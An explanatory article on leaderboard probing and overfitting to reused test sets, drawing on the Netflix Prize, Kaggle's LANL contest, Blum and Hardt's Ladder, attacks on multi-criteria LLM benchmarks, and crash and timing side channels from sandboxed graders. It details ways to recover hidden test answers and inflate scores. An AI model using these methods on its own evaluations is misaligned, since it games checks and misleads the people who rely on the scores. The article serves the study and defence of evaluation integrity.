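For a model with predictions *p* and hidden ratings *y*, the total squared error is the sum of *p*², minus twice the sum of *p* × *y*, plus the sum of *y*². The team can calculate the first sum directly and get the last by submitting all zeros. It can then use the model's reported error to solve for the sum of *p* × *y*, which measures how closely the model's predictions align with the hidden ratings. The standard least-squares formula finds the best weights using only these alignments and the overlaps between the models' predictions.

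Take two models whose squared predictions both average 0.5, and whose predictions multiplied together average 0.3. The submission of zeros has a mean squared error of 1.00, model A has 0.60 and model B has 0.64. A's alignment is (1 + 0.5 − 0.60)/2 = 0.45, and B's is 0.43. The best weights *a* and *b* satisfy

0.5*a* + 0.3*b* = 0.45 and 0.3*a* + 0.5*b* = 0.43,

which gives *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.5. The blend has an error of 0.515, well below either model's, and the team can work that out before submitting it. On Netflix's data, a team had to estimate the sums for the quiz set from all 2.8 million items, since it didn't know which ones were in the quiz half. With a random half that large, the estimate is very close.

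The team that won the prize used this method. Töscher and colleagues describe the final entry as a combination of "nonlinear probe blending and linear quiz blending". The probe set was about 1.4 million ratings that Netflix had released with answers. Teams could validly fit weights on it only for models that had not trained on it. When models were retrained with the probe set included, their RMSEs on the quiz set were 0.0030 to 0.0090 lower than their earlier RMSEs on the probe set. The team had no unused ratings left for weighting the retrained models, but it could use quiz scores instead. Kaggler, an open-source Python library, implements the formula and cites the paper by Töscher and colleagues. It adds a small penalty on large weights, which helps because having many similar models makes the weights sensitive to rounding.

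Fitting weights to quiz scores is adaptive overfitting in principle, but it seems to have hurt the winners' test score very little. Their entry scored 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set. Cinematch, which was not tuned to the quiz scores, also did worse on the test set, going from 0.9514 to 0.9525. So only about 0.0002 of the winners' gap is attributable to their methods. The counting limit helps explain this, because a thousand four-decimal scores between 0 and 1 carry at most about 13,300 bits, compared with 1.4 million ratings.

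Two years later, the winners of KDD Cup 2011, an annual data-mining contest, used the technique on ratings of Yahoo! music. In *Our Solution on Track 1*, Chen describes it as combining models linearly "while fitting the leaderboard feedback". But in *A Linear Ensemble of Individual and Blended Models for Music Rating Prediction*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues warn that tuning models on the leaderboard score is slow, at one submission every eight hours, and risks overfitting. The two positions are compatible because a linear blend has one adjustable weight per model and can only mix existing predictions, whereas repeated tuning can change the models themselves in response to each score.

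### What a ranking score gives away

Many competitions with yes/no answers use *AUC*, the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive item has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guesses score about 0.5. Only the order of the predictions matters, so attackers can't weight individual items as they can with log-loss.

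Whitehill showed in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* that a contestant can recover hidden labels from an AUC score and the order of their predictions. If a contestant ranks four items and the grader reports an AUC of 0.75, the labels from lowest to highest must be negative, positive, negative, positive. No other labeling puts exactly three quarters of the positive-negative pairs in the right order. A perfect score would reveal less, since three labelings produce it.

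On a larger test set, a contestant with a high AUC who knows how many items are positive can be certain of a few labels. Whitehill's example has 45 negatives, 55 positives and an AUC of 0.985. There are 45 × 55 = 2,475 pairs of a positive and a negative, and 1.5% of them, or 37, are in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked items were positive, at least 38 negatives would rank above it, creating more wrong pairs than the 37 that the AUC allows, so all seven must be negative. By the same argument, the top 17 must be positive.

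If the grader had rounded the AUC to three decimals, there could be 38 wrong pairs. The contestant could still be sure of 22 labels (the lowest six and the top 16), only two fewer than the 24 recovered from the unrounded score.

This attack doesn't raise the contestant's score, because every pair involving those 24 items is already in the right order. Whitehill suggests indirect uses for these items' labels. The contestant could add the items to the training data, which helps most when the test items come from a different population than the training items, or use the labels if a later competition reuses the items. Several contestants with high scores but different rankings could also pool the labels each knows for certain.

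Whitehill's other attack does try to raise the score, and it works without knowing the class proportions. The contestant lists every labeling that would give the reported AUC, weights each by its probability under the model, and recalculates the probability for every item. In simulations with 16 items, this produced a small average improvement, which was larger when the first AUC was close to 0.5. Small gains can matter in competitions. Whitehill notes that 0.0003 separated the top two teams in KDD Cup 2015. But the attack requires listing the labelings, which is feasible for 16 items because they have only 65,536. For 1,000 items and an AUC of 0.9, Whitehill's formula gives a lower bound of 6 × 10¹⁹ labelings that fit, far too many to list.

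These results make AUC look safer than it is, because Whitehill assumes that all the predictions differ. Graders normally give half credit for a tied pair, and ties let an attacker ask much simpler questions. If the attacker gives one item a prediction of 1 and all the others 0, the AUC is

½ + 1/(2 × number of positives) if the item is positive, and

½ − 1/(2 × number of negatives) if it is negative.

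One query reveals the label, and the size of the shift shows how many positives or negatives there are. Withholding those numbers, one of the safeguards Whitehill recommends, therefore does little against an attacker who can submit ties. The attacker can also predict 1 for a whole group. The AUC then depends on how many positives the group contains, so the coin-weighing schemes that work on accuracy scores work here too. With 500 positives and 500 negatives, each extra positive in a group of fixed size raises the AUC by 0.002, which is visible at three decimals.

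### The LANL earthquake competition

The most detailed public account of probing concerns a Kaggle competition that Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) and its partners ran from January to June 2019. In the experiment behind it, a machine repeatedly sheared a layer of granular material until it slipped, like a miniature fault. Contestants received short recordings of the sound and had to predict the time left until the next slip. The competition drew 4,521 teams and offered $50,000 in prizes to the top five, according to the organisers' report, *Laboratory earthquake forecasting* (Johnson, Rouet-Leduc and colleagues, 2021).

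The test set had 2,624 segments, each about 0.038 seconds long. The public score was the MAE on 13% of them. Kaggle didn't reveal which ones, or exactly how many. It allowed each team two submissions a day. Towards Data Science's *How to LB probe on Kaggle*, by a member of one team, explains how the team went about finding the answers.

The team first predicted 10 seconds for every segment, which scored 5.982, and then 20 seconds, which scored 15.982. The difference is exactly 10, so no public segment had a true value above 10 seconds. The team then went back to the all-10 predictions but changed 60 random segments to 10,000, and the score rose to 293.051. Each public segment among the 60 added 9,990 to the total error, so there had to be 34.8 public segments for each one changed. The only whole numbers that fit this ratio and a public share near 13% are 10 changed public segments and 348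 public segments in total.

The team submitted more constant predictions to learn how the true values were distributed. When a constant prediction rises from 4 to 5, its error grows for segments with true values below 4 and shrinks for those above 5, so the scores show how many values lie in each range. The team found that values below 4.5 seconds were about twice as common as values between 4.5 and 9.72, with almost none higher. This pattern fits two countdowns to a slip, one starting at 9.72 seconds and the other at 4.5. It also matched a figure in a published article that showed the whole experiment, including what was probably the test period. The team now had all 348 answers, spaced evenly along the two countdowns, but did not know which segment each one belonged to.

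Finding out which segments were public took 88 submissions over 44 days. In each submission, the team predicted 10 for every segment except 30, which got 10 plus 0.348 × 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. There were 348 public segments, so an extra 0.348 seconds on one of them raises the average by exactly 0.001. The rise in the score, counted in thousandths and written in binary, therefore had a 1 for each of the 30 segments that was public. The largest predictions were above 180 million seconds. If Kaggle had rejected predictions above 20 seconds, the team could have tested only five segments at a time with this method and would have needed about 525 submissions, more than the competition allowed.

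### Searching for an arrangement that fits

Probing the 348 public segments one at a time would have taken another 174 days. Even then, rounding would have left each time uncertain by up to 0.17 seconds, or about four places in either direction along a countdown. The team instead used *mixed integer programming*, a method for optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

The program had a yes/no variable for every pairing of a segment with a time, about 121,000 in all, and had to match segments to times one-to-one. Every submission with a known score added a condition: its MAE, calculated as if the arrangement were correct, had to equal the reported score to within 0.0005, the rounding error. The program allowed small violations of these conditions but penalized them heavily. Among the arrangements that fit, it favored those that were likely under the team's ordinary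 model of the recordings.

The team submitted each solution. A correct arrangement would have scored zero, so the actual score measured the solution's error and became another condition for the program's next run. By the end the program was using 353 scores, including 261 from predictions that other contestants had published with their results. A daily submission limit on each team does little to stop this kind of pooling.

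The team had time for only 17 of these submissions. The first scored 1.641, the tenth took first place on the public leaderboard with 1.231, and the sixteenth reached 1.080.

The reconstruction was far from complete, since the times were still wrong by more than a second on average. Specifying one arrangement of 348 items takes about 2,440 bits. By the counting rule, 353 scores could have carried that much, but most of the borrowed scores came from ordinary models that made similar predictions. Towards Data Science reports that the team stopped collecting scores once its solution could predict 95% of further ones to within 0.02, so each new score added very little. The team's own solutions differed much more from earlier ones, but their 17 scores, at under 14 bits each, could supply fewer than 240 bits.

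### From first place to the private ranking

The team did not win. Johnson and colleagues report that the winner, an eight-person team called The Zoo, rose 355 places when Kaggle switched to the private scores and had not led the public ranking on any day. They also say that some of the teams at the top of the public ranking fell. None of the five prize-winning methods they describe involved reconstructing public answers.

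The probing team had the best public MAE, 1.080, and the best private MAE was 2.265. Johnson and colleagues call the worse private results a telltale sign of overfitting, and partly blame slow changes in the experiment. But the gap between 1.080 and 2.265 is a poor measure of overfitting, because the first score came from partly reconstructed answers and the second from a model.

The public segments were probably also easier. The leader had reached 1.396, far below 2.265, six days into the competition, long before anyone could have fitted the public scores very closely. The public part was two particular countdowns, neither longer than 9.72 seconds, whereas Netflix's quiz set was a random half of the data. Even without probing, a contestant who trusted the public score could have ranked badly on the private segments. The drop is also not typical of Kaggle. In *Kaggle Chronicles*, a study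 of 15 years of its competitions, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) conclude that contestants' models generalise well on average.

### Where contestants and organisers draw the line

Whitehill describes using AUC scores to improve a submission as a way to "illegitimately attain higher performance". The LANL team member calls probing a risky strategy that worked, and thanks a teammate for supporting it. Both are describing submitting predictions through the normal page and doing arithmetic on the scores that come back.

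Breaking the submission limit is less controversial. *Netflix* (2007), a blog post about that year's $50,000 Progress Prize, asked how many teams were using several names to infer the hidden ratings. It noted that the winner, BellKor, was followed on the leaderboard by a team called KorBell, and attributed this to the limit of one submission a day. Whitehill also lists extra accounts as an illegal way to get more queries.

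For submissions within the limit, the Netflix contest relied on keeping the test scores secret. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) explains that this guarded against systems that "game" the contest by learning about the quiz set through repeated submissions. Netflix still awarded the prize to Koren's team, whose official documentation openly lists quiz blending, a technique that learns from the quiz set in this way.

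The IOI's standard for programming contests is whether a solution would do as well on an equivalent set of tests, and it separates these cases better than the word "probing" does. Netflix's test half was such a set, and the blend held up on it. The LANL arrangement would be useless on any other segments. Some contestants defend recovered public labels as a little extra training data, which is fair unless the labels reveal something else about the private part. For example, if the organiser has put scans of the same patient in both parts, one recovered label reveals several private ones.

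Some of the LANL prize-winners are harder to classify. The Zoo trained on parts of the training data whose statistics resembled those of the test recordings, and the second-placed contestant adjusted the training set using figures from published work. Neither method needed feedback from the grader. Johnson and colleagues still call the use of the test recordings' statistics "data snooping", because it let contestants tune their models to the test set as if it were a second validation set. However, they consider the idea scientifically useful and suggest that researchers compare different portions of the training data instead.

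## Gaining rank from a reused test set without knowing its labels

The Netflix winners used quiz scores to weight their models without learning any customer's rating. A contestant can make the same kind of gain with no model at all. Blum and Hardt showed that submitting random guesses and combining the lucky ones is enough to climb a leaderboard. Their *boosting attack* has three steps for a test set with yes/no labels:

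1. Submit many lists of labels, choosing every label by coin flip.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50% and discard the others.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right a little more often than it is wrong, and different lists make mistakes on different items, so the vote cancels many of the mistakes. Here is a case with five items and three kept lists:

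| List | Answers | Number correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels | 1 0 1 1 0 | – |
| A | 1 0 1 0 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 0 1 1 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 1 0 1 0 | 3 |
| Majority vote | 1 0 1 1 1 | 4 |

With so few lists, the vote can also do worse than its members, but with hundreds the gain is reliable. On a test set of *n* items, a coin-flip list gets *n*/2 right on average, give or take about √*n*/2. The lists that score in the upper half average about 0.4 × √*n* more correct answers than *n*/2. For 4,000 items, that is about 25 more, so a typical kept list gets 2,025 right, or 50.6%. If the contestant submits 400 lists and keeps about 200 of them, the vote gets about 57% right.

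Blum and Hardt prove that the gain from *k* submissions is of order √(*k*/*n*). By the arithmetic above, the gain is about 0.225 × √(*k*/*n*) when *k* is well below *n*, so doubling it takes four times as many submissions. The contestant can do slightly better by reversing every answer in the discarded lists, which makes them above average too, and adding them to the vote. This raises the result in the example from 57% to 60%.

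The vote is a very inefficient way to recover labels. The coin-weighing schemes identify all 4,000 labels exactly in about 1,000 submissions, by which time the basic vote would be right on only 61%. But the vote needs much less information from the grader. It uses only whether each score is above or below 50%, and Blum and Hardt prove that a gain of the same order is still possible when scores are rounded in steps of up to 1/√*n*, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Kaggle's rounding to five decimals would exceed that limit only on a test set of more than ten billion items. The contestant also doesn't need to know which items count towards the public score.

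### Why the gain disappears on fresh data

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The vote's public score rose with the number of submissions, but its accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%.

The contestant chose which lists to keep by their public scores, so the kept lists agree with the public labels slightly more than chance would predict. Their answers to the other items did not affect the choice, so those answers are still coin flips, and a majority vote over them is no better than chance. The same would be true for any new items, however similar they were to the public ones.

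Serious contestants don't submit coin flips, but their ordinary work can follow the same steps. Someone might train several hundred variants of a model, keep those with above-average public scores and average their predictions. Some of the variants may really be better, and averaging models often helps for legitimate reasons. The rest of the gain comes from luck on the public items, and no one can tell from the public score how much of the gain is luck.

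### The Ladder

The attack depends on the grader giving a fresh score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder instead compares each submission's error rate with the best one displayed so far. If the new error rate is lower by more than a set margin, the Ladder rounds it to a multiple of the margin and displays it. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. With a margin of 0.01, a contestant might see this:

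| Submission | Error rate on the test set | Displayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.312 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.305 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.297 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.291 | 0.30 |

Submission 2 was better than submission 1 and submission 3 was worse, but the contestant can't tell submissions 2 and 3 apart. In the boosting attack, this makes most of the random lists useless. Each new record is harder to beat than the last, so 1,000 coin-flip lists set only about seven records on average, even without a margin. With an ordinary leaderboard, the contestant could identify about 500 lists for the vote.

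The Ladder doesn't try to give an accurate score for every submission. Its aim is that the displayed figure should always be close to the true error rate of the best submission so far, where "true" means the rate on the whole population of cases. Blum and Hardt call the largest difference between the two the *leaderboard error*. They prove that, with a suitable margin, it is very likely to be at most of order

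(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3).

The proof bounds the number of bits needed to describe the displayed scores. With a margin of 0.01, a displayed error rate between 0 and 1 can fall only about 100 times, so listing the changes takes roughly (1/margin) × log(*k*/margin) bits, where *k* is the number of submissions. This grows very slowly with *k*. A larger margin allows fewer updates but makes the displayed scores coarser, and the best compromise gives the cube root.

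Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the gain from boosting by ten on an ordinary leaderboard, but raises the Ladder's limit by about 8% when the test set has a million labels.

The theorem's limit is loose. For 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, even with the best margin, it guarantees only that the displayed figure is within about 22 percentage points of the truth, 19 times in 20. That is twice the 11 points that the attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. With a million labels the guarantee tightens to 3.6 points, but 1,000 random lists would gain only 0.7 points at that size. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing how little the number of submissions matters. The simulated attack is better evidence of how the Ladder performs at realistic sizes.

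In that simulation, Blum and Hardt used a version that sets its margin automatically. It displays a new score only if the improvement exceeds *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new submission and the previous best. With yes/no labels, a submission that differs from the previous best on 100 items must get more than about ten (√100) more items right overall. A small change to a good model can therefore still raise the displayed score. Blum and Hardt describe the rule as a heuristic, partly because it repeats a significance test without correcting for the repetition.

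They also adapted the attack to this version by combining only the lists that had set records. The final public score still differed from the true score by no more than the luckiest random list's score would have by chance, which is about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists and 4,000 labels.

A leaderboard that hides small improvements might frustrate honest contestants or rank them wrongly. To check the ranking, Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest. The only changes the Ladder made were to swap sixth and eighth place in the private top ten and to reorder fifth through seventh in the public top ten. Most of the original top ten were statistically indistinguishable from the leader. The replay shows that the Ladder would have done little harm in that contest. It doesn't show that the Ladder would have prevented overfitting, because there was hardly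 any, or how contestants would have worked with less feedback.

### Extra accounts and added noise

A contestant can use several accounts to get feedback the Ladder would otherwise withhold, since each account has its own previous best. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require a test set ten times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest comparing submissions with the current holder of each rank instead of the contestant's own best, which makes extra accounts useless but gives weaker teams less feedback.

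Other methods add random noise. Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, is for an analyst who has training data and wants to check findings on a separate holdout set. It compares the results on the two sets. If they agree to within a noisy threshold, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with noise added. The analyst therefore learns about the holdout mainly when a finding from the training data fails to hold there.

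In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added noise to the Ladder's comparison with the previous best score and to any new score it displays. The limit on this Shaky Ladder's leaderboard error is proportional to 1/*n*^0.4, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/*n*^(1/3) for the original Ladder. Halving the limit therefore takes about 5.7 times as many labels instead of eight times as many. It would take four times as many even if contestants fixed all their submissions in advance, so no method can improve much further. Hardt also describes an attack that badly biases the original Ladder but fails against the Shaky Ladder.

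*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents compete on open mathematical problems under a rule similar to the Ladder's. To take first place, an agent must beat the leading score by a minimum amount set for each problem. This stops agents from taking the lead with trivial changes or differences in numerical rounding. EinsteinArena has no hidden answers to protect, because it publishes the programs that check the solutions.

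### When several submissions can be the best

The Ladder reveals little because a single score can clearly improve only a limited number of times. Many current benchmarks instead report results for several tasks, and sometimes for safety or cost, and readers weight these according to their own needs. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi showed how much this weakens the Ladder's protection.

In their model, each submission has a *profile*, a list of its error rates on *d* criteria. A user chooses a weighting, such as half for each of two criteria, and the leaderboard reports the best weighted error so far. Their example has three submissions:

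| Submission | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Submission 1 has the lowest error on criterion 1, submission 2 has the lowest average error, and submission 3 cuts the best error on criterion 2 from 0.4 to 0.1. Each is the best under some weighting of the criteria, so each changes what the leaderboard reveals. If the leaderboard showed only the average, submission 3 would not change it.

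Allouah and Duchi define the *frontier capacity* as the length of the longest possible run of submissions in which each beats all the earlier ones by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of 0.1, a run can't exceed 11 submissions. If users may rank models on any one of ten criteria but can't combine them, the limit is 101. If users may combine the criteria in any proportion, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

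The proof of exponential growth uses an idea from error-correcting codes. It assigns each submission a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each criterion except the last. A zero means a lower error on that criterion. Any two strings differ in at least a quarter of their places, and the number of such strings grows exponentially with their length. For each string, some weighting favours the criteria where the string has zeros, and under that weighting its submission beats all the others.

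An attacker can use such a run to get a new answer from every submission, even if the leaderboard is designed to report only the best result. To learn how well a random list of labels agrees with the hidden ones, the attacker builds a submission with a known profile from the run, but with all its error rates shifted slightly by the unknown agreement. The margin is larger than any possible shift, so the submission is certain to be the best under its own weighting. The leaderboard then reports its weighted error, and the attacker subtracts the known part to find the shift.

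### How large the test set has to be

Allouah and Duchi base their theorem that the required test set grows exponentially with the number of criteria on this argument. For a fixed accuracy and any fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only in proportion to log *k*, as with a single score. But with about log *k* criteria, the required size rises to order √*k*. Adding more criteria doesn't raise it further, because a test set of that size is large enough to answer *k* adaptive questions of any kind.

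That last figure assumes carefully chosen noise. If a leaderboard displays exact scores, boosting gains √(*k*/*n*), so *n* must grow in proportion to *k* to keep the gain small. If *n* grows with √*k*, a hundredfold increase in submissions requires a test set ten times as large, whereas if it grows with log *k*, the same increase adds only a fixed amount to the test set.

The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it can't be used to tell whether five or ten criteria are dangerous in practice, but one of Allouah and Duchi's simulations gives an idea of the scale. They used random predictors with a true accuracy of exactly 50% and a test set of 2,000 items. The smallest number of criteria they tried that exposed the results of all 4,095 predictors was 36, or three for each doubling of the number of submissions. At the largest number of submissions, the error in the reported scores was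 more than four times that of a single-score leaderboard.

Hiding the scores and naming only the winner doesn't avoid the problem. The attacker submits two models with the same new profile, one shifted by the unknown quantity and the other by a known amount. The leaderboard names the model with the lower error, which tells the attacker whether the unknown quantity is above or below the known amount. Repeating this with new profiles roughly halves the range each time, until the leaderboard's permitted error prevents further narrowing. With many criteria, the requirement is again of order √*k*.

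### Routing prompts between two language models

Allouah and Duchi tested the problem on real data by attacking four benchmarks for language models. HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite test models on a range of tasks, LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard covers models with downloadable weights. The versions the researchers used had between five and ten criteria.

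The attack is a form of boosting that starts from two good models instead of random guesses. A *router* sends each prompt to either model A or model B. Allouah and Duchi chose pairs of models with different strengths and generated thousands of routers that assigned prompts at random. They used the feedback to keep the routers whose random assignments happened to score well. The final router sent each prompt to whichever model most of the kept routers had chosen. The benchmarks had published every model's result on every question, so scoring a router required no new model runs.

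They compared two restricted kinds of feedback. With *scalar* feedback, the leaderboard reveals only new records in the overall score. With *Pareto* feedback, it reveals a router's separate task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The researchers split the questions repeatedly into a reused part, which gave the feedback, and a held-out part. They called the final router a *false winner* if it beat every real model on the reused part but not on the held-out part. Over 250 splits of each benchmark, the results were:

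| Benchmark | Criteria | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | – | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 | 4.1 |

The score gap is the largest difference, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best held-out score at any stage. The table gives its 90th percentile, so one split in ten had a larger gap.

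On HELM Capabilities, the routers chose between Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3, which ranked seventh and third out of 68 models. With Pareto feedback, the final router had an average rank of 1.3 on the reused questions and 5.7 on the held-out ones, which is between the ranks of the two models. No final router came first on the held-out part of any benchmark in any trial.

The difference between the two kinds of feedback comes from how much they reveal. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback revealed the task scores of about 1,018 random routers per trial, while scalar feedback revealed about two new records. Voting therefore can't explain much of the high false-winner rates with scalar feedback. Allouah and Duchi had submitted the real models first, so a random router could set a record only if it beat all of them on the reused questions. Among thousands of routers, a few sometimes did so by luck.

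The attacks also used far more submissions than an ordinary developer would make. The attack on LiveBench, whose reused part had 204 questions, used 2,048 submissions. The others used 32,768 each on reused parts of 1,064 to 2,721 questions, so the attacks used 10 to 31 submissions per question. The experiment shows that a determined attacker can exploit feedback that looks restrictive, but it doesn't show that a few dozen submissions would have much effect.

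### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also propose a defence, the Frontier Ladder, which extends the Shaky Ladder to several criteria. It can't test each submission only under the current user's weighting, because a later user may weight the criteria differently. If the first submission has errors of 0 and 1 on two criteria and the second has errors of 1 and 0, the second looks worthless to a user who cares only about the first criterion, but it is perfect for one who cares only about the second.

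The Frontier Ladder therefore keeps a set of profiles and checks whether a new one would improve on them by a margin under at least one permitted weighting. If so, it adds noise to the new profile and keeps it. It also adds noise to the check and limits how many profiles it can add. The required test set grows roughly with the square root of the frontier capacity, which is close to the theoretical minimum.

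Adding criteria still raises the requirement. When users can choose any weighting, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of criteria, and with enough criteria the organiser is better off adding noise to every reported score and accepting the √*k* requirement. The Frontier Ladder is more useful when the organiser limits the weightings. If users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches √*k* only when the number of criteria is of order *k*, rather than log *k*. However, this limit means that users who care about a particular mixture of tasks can't get the comparison they need.

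The experiments on real benchmarks tested only a margin, without the Frontier Ladder's noise. On HELM Capabilities, requiring an improvement of more than half a percentage point reduced the rate of false winners from 93.2% to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and from 56.0% to 8.4% with scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but eventually made the published scores less accurate, because they hid real improvements. Allouah and Duchi ask whether simpler methods could work with test sets of realistic size.

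### Evidence from ordinary use

Worst-case attacks show what someone could achieve by designing every submission to exploit the feedback. Most developers are trying to build a better model, so these attacks do not show how often normal development overfits.

The evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. Allouah and Duchi report that a meta-analysis of more than one hundred Kaggle competitions, by Roelofs and colleagues, found little sign of severe overfitting from leaderboard reuse. They also cite tests on newly collected images for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy changed on the new images, but the relative progress between models largely persisted. Models that led only by luck on the old images would have lost their lead on the new ones. A change in accuracy across all models is weaker evidence of overfitting, because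 the new images may be harder.

Bönisch and Losaria found an average difference of 5–10% between public and private Kaggle scores. As in the LANL competition, differences in difficulty can account for part of the gap. Some of the largest gaps arose in forecasting contests, where the private part of the test set came from a later period. In the M5 contest to predict Walmart sales, for example, many top teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had been rising in the public period. The trend ended in June 2016, and their forecasts were too high. The teams had fitted the public period too closely, but they could not have detected this with a larger sample of sales from the same weeks.

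Comparing single changes gives a clearer picture than comparing final scores. Kooklan (2026), in *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound*, did this for one entry in a Kaggle contest on measuring muscles in ultrasound images. The public part had 103 images and the private part had 206. Kooklan collected 65 pairs of submissions that differed by one change and checked whether each change had moved both scores in the same direction:

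| Changes | Same direction on both parts |
|---|---|
| All | 45 of 65 |
| Public effect of 0.01 or more | 23 of 29 |
| Public effect below 0.003 | 12 of 21 |
| Late corrections | 9 of 20 |

The late corrections did no better than chance. Kooklan had chosen most of them for public improvements of 0.002 to 0.004, but estimates that an effect needed to be about 0.011 to 0.017 to stand out from chance on so few images. Together, the corrections in the main entry improved its public score by 0.0092 and worsened its private score by 0.0003. The final scores were 0.239 public and 0.276 private, where lower is better. So the last stage of tuning produced a misleading public score but barely harmed the entry, which finished 69th out of 690.

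Caution didn't always help. Kooklan designed a simpler set of corrections to guard against overfitting, but it did worse on the private images. Kooklan also kept an older model because newer ones scored 0.009 to 0.014 worse on the public images, but the newer models measured angles better on the private ones. These results come from a single entry with a very small public set, where chance differences matter more than on most benchmarks.

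Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary reuse often does little harm because developers who respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Similarity between models may also help. In the Photo Quality contest, the best submissions tended to fail on the same items, so their scores differed less by chance. But Allouah and Duchi's results limit the first explanation. On a benchmark with ten task scores, a developer who responds only to clear improvements can still find many of them, because there are many ways to be the best. The reassuring Kaggle and ImageNet results mostly concern single scores, so they don't settle what happens on such benchmarks.

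ARC Prize gave each entry a single score, but its 10,000 or so reported results all came from the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 unrelated programs each had an even chance of solving each task, the best would probably score about 69 out of 100 by luck. Real entries are much less independent, because many share methods and code. Coin-flip boosting, which combines random guesses that scored well, would also fail because each answer is a grid of coloured squares and a random grid is almost never right. An entrant could still gain by choosing between two working programs on tasks that only one of them solves.

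The count of 10,000 scores therefore measures the opportunity for overfitting, not how much occurred. Allouah and Duchi suggest measuring actual overfitting by tracing which comparisons guided how later models were developed and checking whether the resulting gains persist on fresh samples.

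## Verdicts, crashes and running time as signals

The LANL team could submit only lists of numbers, so it had to work out the hidden answers from the scores. Programming contests, university courses and some machine-learning competitions instead take a program and run it on hidden inputs. The author can write the program to behave differently depending on the input. For example, it might crash if the input begins with an even number, or wait three seconds if it begins with a 3. An author who can see the crash or measure the wait then learns something about the hidden input.

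Organisers normally run submissions in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that blocks network connections and access to other files, so the program can't send the inputs out directly. But the organiser still has to tell the author how the submission did, and the program can influence that report.

The grader normally keeps the expected answers where the program can't read them. A program that can solve the problem can compute the answers itself and signal those. If the program can't solve the problem, its author has to find something the grader does differently after a right answer than after a wrong one.

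### Crashing on purpose

Autoraider, a security exercise from 2022, is built around such a difference. Its author explains the grader and the solution in *WolvSec Security Conference 2022*. The exercise imitates autograder.io, a website that marks programming projects at the University of Michigan. Players must write a function that answers 30 yes/no questions about a randomly chosen person. The grader picks each answer by coin flip, which gives 2³⁰ (more than a billion) possible answer keys, so no honest program can be expected to pass.

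Players may upload as many programs as they like before asking for a grade. They win if the latest upload passed every test. Otherwise, the grader draws a new key.

The grader runs through the questions in a fixed order and stops at the first wrong answer. It then shows the same "submitted" page that it shows when every answer is right. If the program crashes, the grader shows an error message instead. A player can therefore write a program that guesses the answer to one question and crashes on the next. The error message appears only if the guess is right, because a wrong guess stops the grader before it reaches the next question.

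If the key begins yes, no, no, the first three submissions go like this:

| Submission | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Reply | Answer learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guess no | crash | – | – | Ordinary page | Question 1 is yes |
| 2 | yes | guess no | crash | – | Error | Question 2 is no |
| 3 | yes | no | guess no | crash | Error | Question 3 is no |

After question 30, the grader runs one more test, about a person who has not been born yet, and the answer is always "no". The player can make the submission crash on that test to check the guess for question 30. Thirty probing submissions reveal all the answers, and the player can use them in the 31st.

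Each reply carries one bit, so no method could reliably find a 30-bit key in fewer than 30 such replies. If the grader also gave the number of the first failed test, the player could guess all the remaining answers at once and learn the correct answer to that test and every one before it. This would reveal two answers per submission on average, so about 15 submissions would be enough.

The exercise's author designed this grader to be beaten, so its weakness is not evidence that autograder.io has the same one. The system was otherwise sound. The author saw no practical way out of the sandbox, and the grader never recorded a pass on a test that the program had failed.

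### Sending numbers as delays

Luke Champine used running time, a much wider channel, to take first place on a problem in Game of Codes, a programming competition with ten problems and two or three tests for each. Champine explains in *Hacking a ProgComp with Side Channels* that the competition blocked network calls, made the file system read-only and hid the program's output. But it published how long each test took, because it ranked programs with equal points by speed.

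The ranking also gave contestants a reason to want the tests. A program that contains the answers only has to identify which test it is running and print the matching answer, however hard the original problem was.

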